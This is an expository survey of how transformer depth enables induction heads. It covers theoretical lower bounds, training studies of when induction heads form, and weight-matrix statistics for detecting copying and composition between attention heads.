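### A bound for any fixed number of layers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) bases those rules on the causal mask. Each player holds one block of the text. In every layer, a player can question the players with earlier blocks and remember their replies, but the earlier players forget the questions, because a position in a transformer never receives information from later positions.

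The maximum message length is the product of the length of the questioner's block, twice the number of heads, the head dimension and the precision. The player holding the second half can therefore ask one question per token, so the string comparison remains easy. To make a task hard, the earlier blocks have to be much longer than the later ones.

Their task composes functions in an order that prevents doubling. For two functions, the text contains a table for $f_2$, then a table for $f_1$, then a number $a$, and finally a number $w$. The answer is $f_2(w, f_1(a))$. Three layers can find it:

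1. The position of $a$ looks up $f_1(a)$.
2. The last position copies that value from the position of $a$.
3. The last position, which now has both $w$ and $f_1(a)$, looks up the answer in the table for $f_2$.

In a two-layer model, the position of $a$ holds $f_1(a)$ after the first layer but can never attend to $w$. It could collect the values of $f_2$ for every possible $w$, but a small model doesn't have room to store them. In the $k$-hop task, each position could compute part of the chain in advance. Here, the numbers needed for later steps are at the end of the text, where earlier positions can't attend to them.

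To prove that no other method works, Chen and colleagues go through the layers one at a time. After each layer, they find a large set of early functions that all produce the same replies for a large set of later inputs. After the last layer, many versions of the final function still have the same effect on the position that must answer, so the model gives the same answer for all of them. That answer can always be correct only if these versions agree at every argument the later inputs can produce, and there are too many versions and too many arguments for that to happen.

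The result holds for any constant number of layers $L$ and doesn't depend on a conjecture. A transformer with $L+1$ layers can compose $L$ functions with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the text. With $L$ layers, the number of parameters needed for the same task must grow as a power of $n$. Adding a layer therefore continues to help beyond two layers, at least for transformers with MLPs. The lower bound also covers attention-only models, but the $(L+1)$-layer solution may use an MLP after each attention layer, so the theorem doesn't establish the same gap for attention-only models.

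As a practical limit, the bound is extremely weak. It excludes a model only if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $d$ is now the dimension of each head. For two layers the exponent is 1/256. A two-layer model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $Hdp = 12{,}288$, so the theorem would begin to exclude it at a text length of about $10^{1047}$ tokens. Bounds of this kind are also tied to the causal mask. For transformers whose positions can attend in both directions, Chen and colleagues show that a similar bound would settle long-standing open questions about the limits of circuits.

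Later work has extended the method but doesn't seem to have produced a two-layer bound at realistic lengths. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) adapts the proof to models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper variant. *InfoFlow* (2026) gives another task that separates one layer from two, but it proves a limit only for one layer. The proof uses two inputs whose correct outputs differ by $4\varepsilon$ but which become almost indistinguishable after a single attention layer. A two-layer model with one head per layer can get within $\varepsilon$ of the right output.

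### Depth as nested counting

Unlike the last few results, the depth hierarchy of Yang and colleagues is about transformers that use the same parameters for every text length, so it is more relevant to whether a trained model generalises to longer texts. Their transformers have a causal mask but, in the main theorem, no position encodings. The researchers do not round the sums inside attention, because attention weights on the order of $1/n$ would then round to zero in long texts.

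These transformers can compute exactly what programs in a small language called C-RASP can. A program may check the current symbol, count the earlier positions that satisfy some condition, and compare such counts. The conditions can contain counts, and a program's depth is the number of levels of nested counts. A transformer with $k$ layers corresponds to a program of depth $k$.

In the block-counting task, every string starts with a, and at each position the model must output whether the string so far has the full number of blocks. For three blocks, the rule is that the current symbol is a and at least one b has occurred, which takes one count. For four blocks, the current symbol must be b and at least one earlier a must have a b before it. This requires one count nested inside another, so it takes two layers. In general, $k$ layers are enough for $k+2$ blocks but not for $k+3$.

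The proof removes one level of nesting at a time. Plotting the number of a's against the number of b's turns a string into a path, and each innermost comparison of counts divides the plane along a straight line. Any large enough region contains a smaller rectangle that none of these lines cross. While the path is inside it, the results of the innermost comparisons don't change, so the program doesn't need them there. Steering the path into the rectangle uses up one block. At depth 1 only the totals remain, and these are the same whether the a's or the b's come first in the rectangle, even though the two orders give different numbers of blocks.

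Yang and colleagues trained transformers with one to ten layers on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400. They counted a string as correct only if the model was right at every position.

| Blocks | Predicted number of layers | Accuracy at that depth | Accuracy with one layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 100% | 51% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 37% |
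| 7 | 5 | 100% | 49% |
| 8 | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| 9 | 7 | 95% | 66% |
| 10 | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| 11 | 9 | 96% | 31% |
| 12 | 10 | 62% | 27% |

Up to 11 blocks, the predicted depth is the smallest at which accuracy reaches 95 per cent. At 12 blocks, even models of the predicted depth fall well short of 95 per cent. Training could be the problem, since the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. Models one layer too shallow still get up to 77 per cent of the strings right, which is consistent with the theorem because it rules out only success at every length.

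Yang and colleagues also prove a hierarchy for transformers with several common position encodings, using a different family of strings. They didn't test it, because they expect the failures of shallow models to appear only on extremely long inputs.

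## What models of each depth learn in training

A two-layer model can perform induction with the right weights, but training might teach it only more skip-trigrams. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training to see whether and when induction heads form. The small models among them had one to six layers with 12 heads each, some with MLPs and some without. Each was trained once, on about 10 billion tokens.

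### An abrupt change from two layers up

The main measure is the in-context learning score, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Early in training, the loss is less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Within a short period the gap widens to about 0.4 nats and stays there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the small models, the change comes after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. It occurs in every model with at least two layers, while the standard one-layer model never develops much in-context learning.

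Induction heads form in the same period. Olsson and colleagues gave the models random tokens with a repeated stretch and measured how much of each head's attention went to the token that induction would copy. This share rises sharply for a few heads in the deeper models, but for none in the one-layer model. The deeper models' loss curves also have a visible bump in this period, and the curves of the small multi-layer models first separate from the one-layer model's.

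Individual predictions change as one would expect if induction were responsible. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "leys", the last token of the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", becomes much easier to predict. "Potter" becomes harder to predict in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The final score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although they may not use context equally well. The score leaves out the first 50 tokens, and larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten.

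The training schedule is unlikely to have caused the change. The learning rate rose during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the change, but the one-layer model had the same schedule and shows no such change. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models one at a time, and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models appears to come from induction heads. They acknowledge that the model may be learning to compose layers in general at this point in training, and that induction heads may be only one result. This possibility matters more for large models.

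A later experiment gives another reason for caution about timing. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes transformers trained on a small relational task, in which second-layer heads began to attend like induction heads just as the in-context loss fell. When the researchers removed these heads one at a time, the only large drop in performance came from removing a head that barely attended like an induction head. The other heads also mattered, but they apparently depended on information from this one.

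### Keys that include the previous token

Olsson and colleagues tested whether one-layer models miss the change because they have no earlier layer with a previous-token head, by building a substitute into the attention layer. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ has one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, and the key at position $j$ becomes a mixture of two keys:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h .$$

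The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha^h$ into a number between 0 and 1. Because only the keys change, a head with $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ close to 0 finds positions by the token before them but still copies the token at the position itself, as induction requires.

In the earlier example "fep dax wug fep dax", a match scored 10. With $\sigma(\alpha^h) = 0$, the final "dax" gives "wug" 99.98 per cent of its attention, as in the two-layer model. With $\sigma(\alpha^h) = 0.2$, "wug" gets 99.4 per cent. An equal mixture fails because both occurrences of "dax" score as high as "wug", which gets only a third of the attention. Training therefore has to move $\alpha^h$ well away from an equal mixture, but not to an exact value.

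Of otherwise identical one-layer models, only those with smeared keys went through the abrupt change. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than those without. Olsson and colleagues present these results as training curves and conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large gain in in-context learning.

The one-layer result also shows that composition in general isn't necessary for the change, because a one-layer model can't compose layers. Other kinds of composition could still contribute to the change in larger models.

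### Which part of the circuit forms first

Bietti and colleagues trained models on synthetic text that mixes fixed bigrams with trigger characters whose successors change between sequences, which makes it possible to watch the parts of an induction head form separately. Their one-layer models predicted these successors much less accurately than their two-layer models. But on triggers that had already occurred, the one-layer models reached 55 per cent accuracy, far above the 1.5 per cent expected from guessing among 65 equally likely characters, so they had clearly learned to use something in the context. A trigger's successor appears after every occurrence of the trigger, so it tends to be unusually common in that sequence. A head that raises the predicted probability of frequent characters can therefore improve accuracy without any information about what each one followed, and this may explain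 much of the 55 per cent.

To study the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues used a simplified two-layer model with fixed random embeddings and a single linear layer in place of the MLPs. For each trained matrix, they computed a recall score, the share of intended pairs for which the matrix scores the right partner highest. When they trained all the matrices together, the model learned the fixed bigrams quickly and the induction head more slowly.

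They then trained the induction head alone, freezing some of its matrices for the first 300 steps. The output matrix $W_O^2$, which turns an attended token into a higher logit for that token, can learn its pairs while attention is still uniform, because the correct successor is always somewhere in the earlier text and raising the logit of every character that has occurred helps on average. The matching matrices $W_{QK}^2$ and $W_{QK}^1$ learned nothing until the output matrix had formed, because attending to the right position helps only if the head then copies the token there. $W_{QK}^2$ was easier to learn first than $W_{QK}^1$. The circuit therefore forms roughly in reverse, from the output back to the previous-token head.

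Bietti and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps in this order are enough to produce the mechanism.

Learning was slower when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when the triggers varied between sequences. The first two conditions give the output matrix fewer examples, and the third requires the second layer to store matches for more characters.

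### Markov chains that change with every text

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) removed the fixed bigrams. They generated each training sequence from a new Markov chain with random transition probabilities. Usually the chain had two or three symbols and the sequence was 100 symbols long. Because the chain changes with every sequence, the model has to estimate the transition probabilities from that sequence alone.

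Two strategies serve as reference points. The unigram strategy counts how often each symbol has occurred. The bigram strategy counts only the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. If symbol $j$ has followed the current symbol $c_j$ times out of $N$, and there are $k$ symbols, its estimate is $(c_j+1)/(N+k)$. These four texts, all ending in 1, show how the strategies differ:

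| Text | Number of 1s | After earlier 1s: 0 / 1 | Bigram estimate for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 0101 01 | 6 | 3 / 2 | 43% |
| 1110 1010 01 | 6 | 3 / 2 | 43% |
| 1110 0011 01 | 6 | 2 / 3 | 57% |
| 1110 1100 01 | 6 | 2 / 3 | 57% |

The unigram strategy gives the same prediction whatever the current symbol is. Edelman and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's predictions and those of each strategy throughout training. Two-layer attention-only models began with uniform predictions, moved quickly to the unigram strategy and stayed near it for a long time. Their loss then dropped sharply a second time as they reached the bigram strategy, which is close to the best possible result. By then, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Ten runs with different random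 seeds went through the same phases at somewhat different times.

One-layer models stopped at the unigram level. Training them eight times as long did not notably improve them. The result was the same with or without MLPs, and with either absolute or relative positions.

No training could have made an attention-only layer with a single head implement the bigram strategy exactly. The four texts differ only in the middle block. At each position in that block, the first two texts have one 0 and one 1 between them, and so do the last two. By the same cancellation that rules out two-bit parity, the logit difference (the logit for 1 minus the logit for 0) multiplied by the head's softmax denominator has the same total over the first two texts as over the last two. The bigram strategy requires the first total to be negative and the second to be positive, so no weights can implement it. This argument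 doesn't limit how close the head could come on average, and it doesn't extend to models with an MLP.

Edelman and colleagues also trained a minimal model with one attention step, no softmax and keys that mix in symbols from any distance back. The mixing weights $v_1, v_2, \dots$ depend only on distance, with $v_1$ for the symbol itself and $v_2$ for the one before it. This extends smeared keys, which mix in only the previous symbol. The model learned the bigram strategy and spent little or no time at the unigram stage.

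### Why the plateau occurs

The minimal model is simple enough that Edelman and colleagues could work out its first gradient steps exactly, for two symbols and equal starting weights. The first step moves the matching matrix towards pairing each symbol with itself, as induction requires. It doesn't move the mixing weights in a useful direction, and increases $v_1$ the most. If the matching matrix is still nearly uniform at that point, a large $v_1$ gives the unigram strategy. $v_2$ doesn't grow fastest until the second step. The first layer of a transformer may learn slowly for the same reason, since looking one position back has little value until the second layer can use the result.

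The calculation also predicts that training will temporarily strengthen attention to symbols at every odd distance back. Suppose each of two symbols repeats with probability $a$. The correlation between symbols $m$ steps apart is then $(2a-1)^m$. For odd $m$, it is positive if the chain tends to repeat and negative if it tends to alternate, while for even $m$ it is never negative. Looking back three steps therefore gives a weaker version of the same information as looking back one. The trained transformers developed this odd-distance pattern shortly before their second drop in loss, which suggests that the minimal model captures part of how they learn.

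The unigram strategy seems to delay the better one. In two-symbol chains where both symbols repeat with the same probability, the two are equally common in the long run, so counting them doesn't help predict the next symbol. Transformers trained on chains close to this kind learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when Edelman and colleagues tested them on the original chains.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) suggests that a previous-token head can appear abruptly without a second layer. It analyses a single attention layer that only has to learn to copy the previous token. Its theory predicts a phase transition and relates the amount of data needed to the sequence length. The theory is Bayesian and doesn't follow gradient descent step by step, so it doesn't directly explain the plateau, but it weakens the case that all abruptness comes from interactions between layers.

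*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited data and don't test whether the model still works when the distribution of chains changes. The first point is right, since they draw every sequence from a new chain. The second is only partly right, because their appendix tracks the trained models' loss on two other kinds of chain.

### Stages in a small language model

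Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar stages in a model trained on natural text. Their two-layer attention-only model had eight heads per layer, 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. They divided training into periods at plateaus in the local learning coefficient, an estimate that is higher when the weights can vary less without raising the loss, and looked for changes in behaviour within each period.

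| Training steps | What changed | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approached the corpus bigram frequencies | Cross-entropy with those frequencies, which fell to 0.3 nats above the minimum |
| 900–6,500 | The model began to use position and predict common sequences of three and four tokens | Loss with the position vectors set to zero; loss on common sequences compared with other text |
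| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token | Attention to that token in random sequences |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and in-context learning improved | Attention to the earlier match in random sequences; in-context learning score |

They found no significant change after step 17,000. Each step covered about 100,000 tokens, so the induction heads formed between roughly 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens. This range overlaps with the one Olsson and colleagues found, although the models and data differ. The heads that later formed the circuit began to compose in the second period, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction.

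Hoogland and colleagues use "bigram" for frequencies over the whole corpus, which a zero-layer model can represent, while Edelman and colleagues use it for frequencies within one text, which require something like induction. Edelman and colleagues used a new chain each time, so the best prediction without context was uniform, and their models started there. The models then learned counting, which a copying head can do in one layer, and after that the bigram strategy, which they learned only with two layers. Both studies therefore find an order similar to the one Elhage and colleagues describe for models of increasing depth.

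The resemblance is weakest in the middle, because Hoogland and colleagues tested runs of adjacent tokens, while a skip-trigram can have any number of tokens between its first two. A one-layer model can predict such runs better with a head that attends to the previous token, but the score would not detect most of the copying that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on the same task. Like the two-layer model, it came closest to the bigram frequencies at step 900, then began to use position and to improve on common sequences. However, step 900 is the second stage boundary in the one-layer model and the first in the two-layer model. Other two-layer runs went through similar stages, but the researchers don't claim that the stages are universal. They suspect that the small vocabulary made the first plateau more pronounced by making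 each bigram more frequent.

### Why one-layer models fail to learn induction

Olsson and colleagues trained ordinary and smeared-key one-layer models on the same text, and only those with smeared keys went through the phase change. A lack of suitable data therefore can't explain why the ordinary models didn't. Data does affect how quickly a capable model learns induction, and whether induction would improve its predictions. If every text comes from the same Markov chain, the corpus bigrams already give the best predictions.

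Poor optimisation is harder to rule out. The smeared-key experiment shows that gradient descent finds induction in one layer when a simple solution is available, but smearing also lets the layer compute more, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary layer has no good solution or has one that is too hard to find. Edelman and colleagues trained for longer, which makes slow learning a less likely explanation, but a model can stay near a poor solution however long it trains.

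Limited expressivity is the most direct explanation for attention-only models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which trains two attention-only layers with one head each, gives the usual reason for needing both layers, which is that the token to be copied and the later occurrence of its predecessor initially share no information. A counting argument also shows that one attention-only layer with 12 heads, the size that Olsson and colleagues trained, cannot perform exact induction on all 501-token texts. However, their score is an average over ordinary text, so a model can fail on some texts and still score well. Nobody has derived the missing quarter of a nat from these limits.

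Limited expressivity is a weaker explanation for the failures of one-layer models that have an MLP after the attention layer. For the 256-character sequences of Bietti and colleagues, the size theorem of Sanford and colleagues requires a size of only 43, which one head with 128 dimensions exceeds even at one bit of precision. For the 100-symbol sequences of Edelman and colleagues, it requires 17, which their 16 dimensions reach at two bits. Bietti and colleagues suggest that their one-layer models failed because a single attention layer has difficulty relating three positions at once. However, a large enough MLP could in principle recover such relations from a head that copies the whole text, so these models may have failed because the MLP was too small or because it was difficult to train it to do this.

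## Identifying copying and composition from weight matrices

The training studies recognised induction heads mostly by their behaviour, but Elhage and colleagues also looked for them in the weights alone. They reduced a head's huge tables to single numbers, using one statistic for copying and another for how much of an earlier head's output a later head reads.

### Eigenvalues and copying

The OV table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ turns a mixture of attended tokens into a change in the logits. An eigenvector $v$ is a mixture that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. Most eigenvectors have entries of both signs, so they describe two groups of tokens. For example, if plural words have positive entries and singular words have negative ones, attending to plural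 words raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular words, and attending to singular words does the opposite. A negative eigenvalue reverses these effects. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe mixtures that turn into other mixtures.

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries $M_{aa}$, the amounts by which the tokens raise their own logits. If the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones, tokens therefore raise their own logits on average. A positivity score expresses this balance:

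$$p(M) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} .$$

The score is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is a positive real number and −1 if every one is negative. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this formula and describes the score as the fraction of positive eigenvalues, but it is the balance between positive and negative eigenvalues, weighted by their magnitudes. Unlike a fraction of eigenvalues, the score can be negative, and it is −0.65 for the QK matrix of one head in that paper's model.

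An analyst can find the nonzero eigenvalues of $M$ without building the full table, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$, then $M = AB$, and $BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$ is only 64 by 64.

Here are three tables for a vocabulary of two tokens. Each column gives the effect of one attended token on both logits.

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

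In $M_1$, each token raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. The mixture (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), and (1, −1) stays the same, so the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and the score is 4/4 = 1. In $M_2$, each token raises the other's logit more than its own. The mixture (1, 1) still becomes (3, 3), but (1, −1) becomes (−1, 1), so the eigenvalues are 3 and −1 and the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

A score of 0.5 overstates the copying in $M_2$, which makes each attended token less likely than the other one. The eigenvalue of 3 comes from raising both logits equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting each column's mean removes this shared shift, giving $M_2$ eigenvalues of −1 and 0 and a score of −1, while $M_1$ still scores 1. With 50,000 tokens, the shared shift is one direction among many and probably affects the score less.

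As a baseline for the score, Elhage and colleagues compare their tables with Ginibre matrices, which have random Gaussian entries. Their eigenvalues are as likely to be negative as positive, and many are complex. OV tables of randomly initialised models looked much the same. For a 64 by 64 Gaussian matrix, the score has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so chance would almost never produce a score near 1. In the trained one-layer model, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. On this basis, Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads, which agreed with their reading of the tables themselves.

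### When positive eigenvalues mislead

The third table, $M_3$, has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and therefore a perfect score, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. This is possible because the two eigenvectors, (2, −3) and (1, −1), are only about 11 degrees apart. A symmetric table has perpendicular eigenvectors, and if its eigenvalues are all positive, its diagonal entries are too. But OV tables need not be symmetric. Elhage and colleagues warn about such cases and say that positive eigenvalues show only that a matrix is "copying on average", as $M_3$ is, since its diagonal entries average 1.5.

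"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" considers two alternatives: looking at the diagonal directly, and counting how often a token's own logit is the one it raises most, or is among the $k$ it raises most. The top-$k$ count allows for variants with a capital letter or a leading space.

| Statistic | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity score | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Positivity score after subtracting column means | 1 | −1 | 1 |
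| Tokens that raise their own logit | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tokens that raise their own logit most | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The count in the last row is closest to what matters for prediction, since adding a constant to a column can't change it. But it treats a narrow lead the same as a wide one, and it misses looser kinds of copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb forms. Such a head doesn't necessarily favour the exact token it attends to. All the measures were consistent for the heads in the one-layer model, and Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue score but didn't claim it was the best.

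The ranks of the diagonal entries can also help identify a head that lowers the logits of tokens it attends to, since these entries should then be the most negative in their columns. *Copy Suppression* examines a GPT-2 head that seems to do this, using a table that passes each embedding through the first MLP layer before applying the head. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78.24 per cent of the time.

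For larger models, *ReDeEP* (2024) proposes estimating the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues from the trace, the sum of the diagonal. However, the trace depends on the eigenvalues' sizes as well as how many are positive or negative, so eigenvalues of 5, −1 and −1 give a positive trace although most of them are negative. *ReDeEP* calibrates the estimate with a theorem that places every eigenvalue within some distance of a diagonal entry. This distance is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row, and with 50,000 tokens it will usually be too large to narrow down the eigenvalues much. The estimate is also less necessary than it seems, because the exact calculation takes little compute with the reordered product.

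All these statistics treat each head separately. If two heads attend to the same positions, their combined output depends only on the sum of their OV tables, so either head could score badly even if the pair copies perfectly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* raises the general problem that one function may be spread over several heads and appear only after the layer adds their outputs.

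### Measuring composition

For each kind of composition between a first-layer head $g$ and a second-layer head $h$, Elhage and colleagues measure how large the product of the relevant matrices is compared with its factors:

$$C_Q = \frac{\|W_{QK}^{h\top} W_{OV}^g\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^h\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^g\|_F}, \qquad C_K = \frac{\|W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^h\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^g\|_F}, \qquad C_V = \frac{\|W_{OV}^h W_{OV}^g\|_F}{\|W_{OV}^h\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^g\|_F} .$$

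The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the two separate norms removes the overall scale of the weights.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the score easier to interpret. It splits any matrix into parts that each read one direction of the stream, multiply what they find by a strength (the singular value), and write the result along another direction. Suppose $g$ writes along the directions $u_j$ with strengths $s_j$, and $h$ reads along the directions $v_i$ with strengths $r_i$. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, show that

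$$C^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_i^2\, s_j^2\, (v_i^\top u_j)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2 \,\sum_j s_j^2} .$$

This is a weighted average of squared cosines, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so random matrices score about 0.036, the square root of 1/768. Elhage and colleagues estimate such a baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtract it.

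Sharing part of the residual stream is not enough to give two heads a high score. If $h$ reads exactly the 64 directions that $g$ writes, and both heads use all of them equally, $C^2$ is 1/64 and the score is only 0.125. The score can be higher only if the heads concentrate their strength on fewer directions.

### The 2021 figure and its correction

Elhage and colleagues' original figure for the two-layer model they analysed showed significant K-composition with only one first-layer head, and no significant Q- or V-composition. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two back. The heads that read from it were the induction heads.

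That figure was wrong. Chris Olah later explained that their software for low-rank matrices reordered products to save time, as the eigenvalue calculation does. Reordering preserves eigenvalues and traces but not Frobenius norms. For instance,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

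and the norms are 1 and 0. For K-composition, the software should have computed the norm of $W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_O^g W_V^g$. It instead computed the norm of either $W_K^h W_O^g W_V^g W_Q^{h\top}$ or $W_V^g W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_O^g$.

From right to left, the first of these products starts with the directions that the query of $h$ reads, passes through $g$, and ends with the directions that the key of $h$ reads. It is large only if $g$ reads from the same part of the stream as the query. An induction head needs this because it compares the current token with a preceding token that $g$ has moved. The faulty statistic therefore responded strongly to induction circuits and filtered out other composition.

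In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as prominent as before. The figure also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. More than one first-layer head therefore takes part in significant composition, which weakens the suggestion that most of the other heads amount to extra skip-trigram heads. Elhage and colleagues had also remarked, alongside the faulty figure, that most heads compose much less than random matrices do, but they don't repeat this in the correction.

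The error appears in no other figure. It doesn't affect the induction heads' behaviour on repeated random tokens, the small effect of virtual heads on the loss, or the eigenvalue results, for which reordering is valid. The central finding also has independent support from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. In a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, he reports that K-composition with a previous-token head dominates the QK circuits of induction heads in other two-layer attention-only models.

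The number of previous-token heads that take part seems to vary. Scherlis often found one head of each kind, whereas *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identifies three previous-token heads in one model. Each of the three was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy.

### Testing matching and copying together

A large composition score shows that $h$ reads what $g$ writes, but not how $h$ uses it. Elhage and colleagues therefore apply the eigenvalue statistic to both steps of induction, using the OV table of $h$ for copying and the K-composition table $W = W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_{OV}^g W_E$ for matching. Positive eigenvalues of $W$ suggest that tokens, or groups of similar tokens, give high attention scores to themselves. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads by both measures, all the induction heads were in the corner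 where both are highest. In the earlier example with "dax", "wug" and "fep", the two tables are 10 times and 5 times the identity matrix, so the head scores 1 on both measures.

They acknowledge that this might be circular, since they first noticed these heads for their large K-composition and then tested them partly on the K-composition term. They answer that a large term need not be positive, and that nothing in the selection favoured positive OV tables either. The algebra supports this answer, because reversing the sign of $W_{OV}^g$ leaves every composition score unchanged but makes all the eigenvalues of $W$ negative, and a head with those weights would avoid matches. The sign reversal also leaves the quantity that the faulty software computed unchanged, so the correction doesn't weaken the answer.

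The two measures can also differ. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes second-layer heads whose QK circuit resembles the identity matrix and whose OV circuit resembles its negative. These heads find similar vectors and then subtract them.

Neither table contains information about position, though. If $g$ attended two tokens back but otherwise had the same matrices, $h$ would get the same two scores but copy the wrong token. We therefore need to combine the joint test with evidence that $g$ attends to the previous token.

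### Later weight statistics

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tracked similar statistics during training. Their attention-only model had two layers with one head each and learned to copy repeated stretches of 10 to 19 tokens. They multiplied the second layer's QK matrix by the first layer's OV matrix and measured how many standard deviations the product's average diagonal entry was above the average of all its entries. They also took the ten strongest directions that the second layer reads and the ten strongest that the first layer writes, and found the largest cosine between the two sets. Both measures rose abruptly just as the model began to copy stretches of 25 tokens drawn from a different distribution. These statistics suit a model with only one possible pair of heads, since the analyst doesn't have to search for the right pair.

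In larger models, the hard part is finding which heads compose. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the composition score on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The test used heads already known to interact when the model completes a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

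To fix this, Merullo and colleagues split a head by SVD and score each of its 64 parts separately. For a part of $g$ that writes along $u$, the K-composition score reduces to $\|W_{QK}^h u\| / \|W_{QK}^h\|_F$, so the other 63 directions no longer hide a single important one. In one head that stops the model from repeating "John", one part had a composition score with the name-copying head that was five standard deviations above the average. By following such parts, they recovered much of the known circuit without running the model.

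The method worked for Q- and V-composition but not for the K-composition of induction heads. No part stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests this is because heads that detect identical tokens need not test for a low-dimensional subspace. To tell thousands of tokens apart, an induction head probably has to compare them along many directions, so its signal is spread over many parts.

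Yamagiwa and colleagues instead compare the whole spaces that two heads use and ignore the strengths. Their projection kernel is

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two spaces, taken from the closest pair of directions onwards. It ranges from 0 to 64 and, in simple cases, counts shared dimensions. Their formula for random spaces gives an average of 5.33 for heads of GPT-2's size, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so even a modest overlap stands out.

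The two scores can disagree sharply. Suppose $g$ writes along $x$ with strength 10 and along $y$ with strength 1, and compare two later heads:

| Later head reads | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ with strength 10, $z$ with strength 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| $x$ with strength 1, $y$ with strength 10 | 0.14 | 2 |

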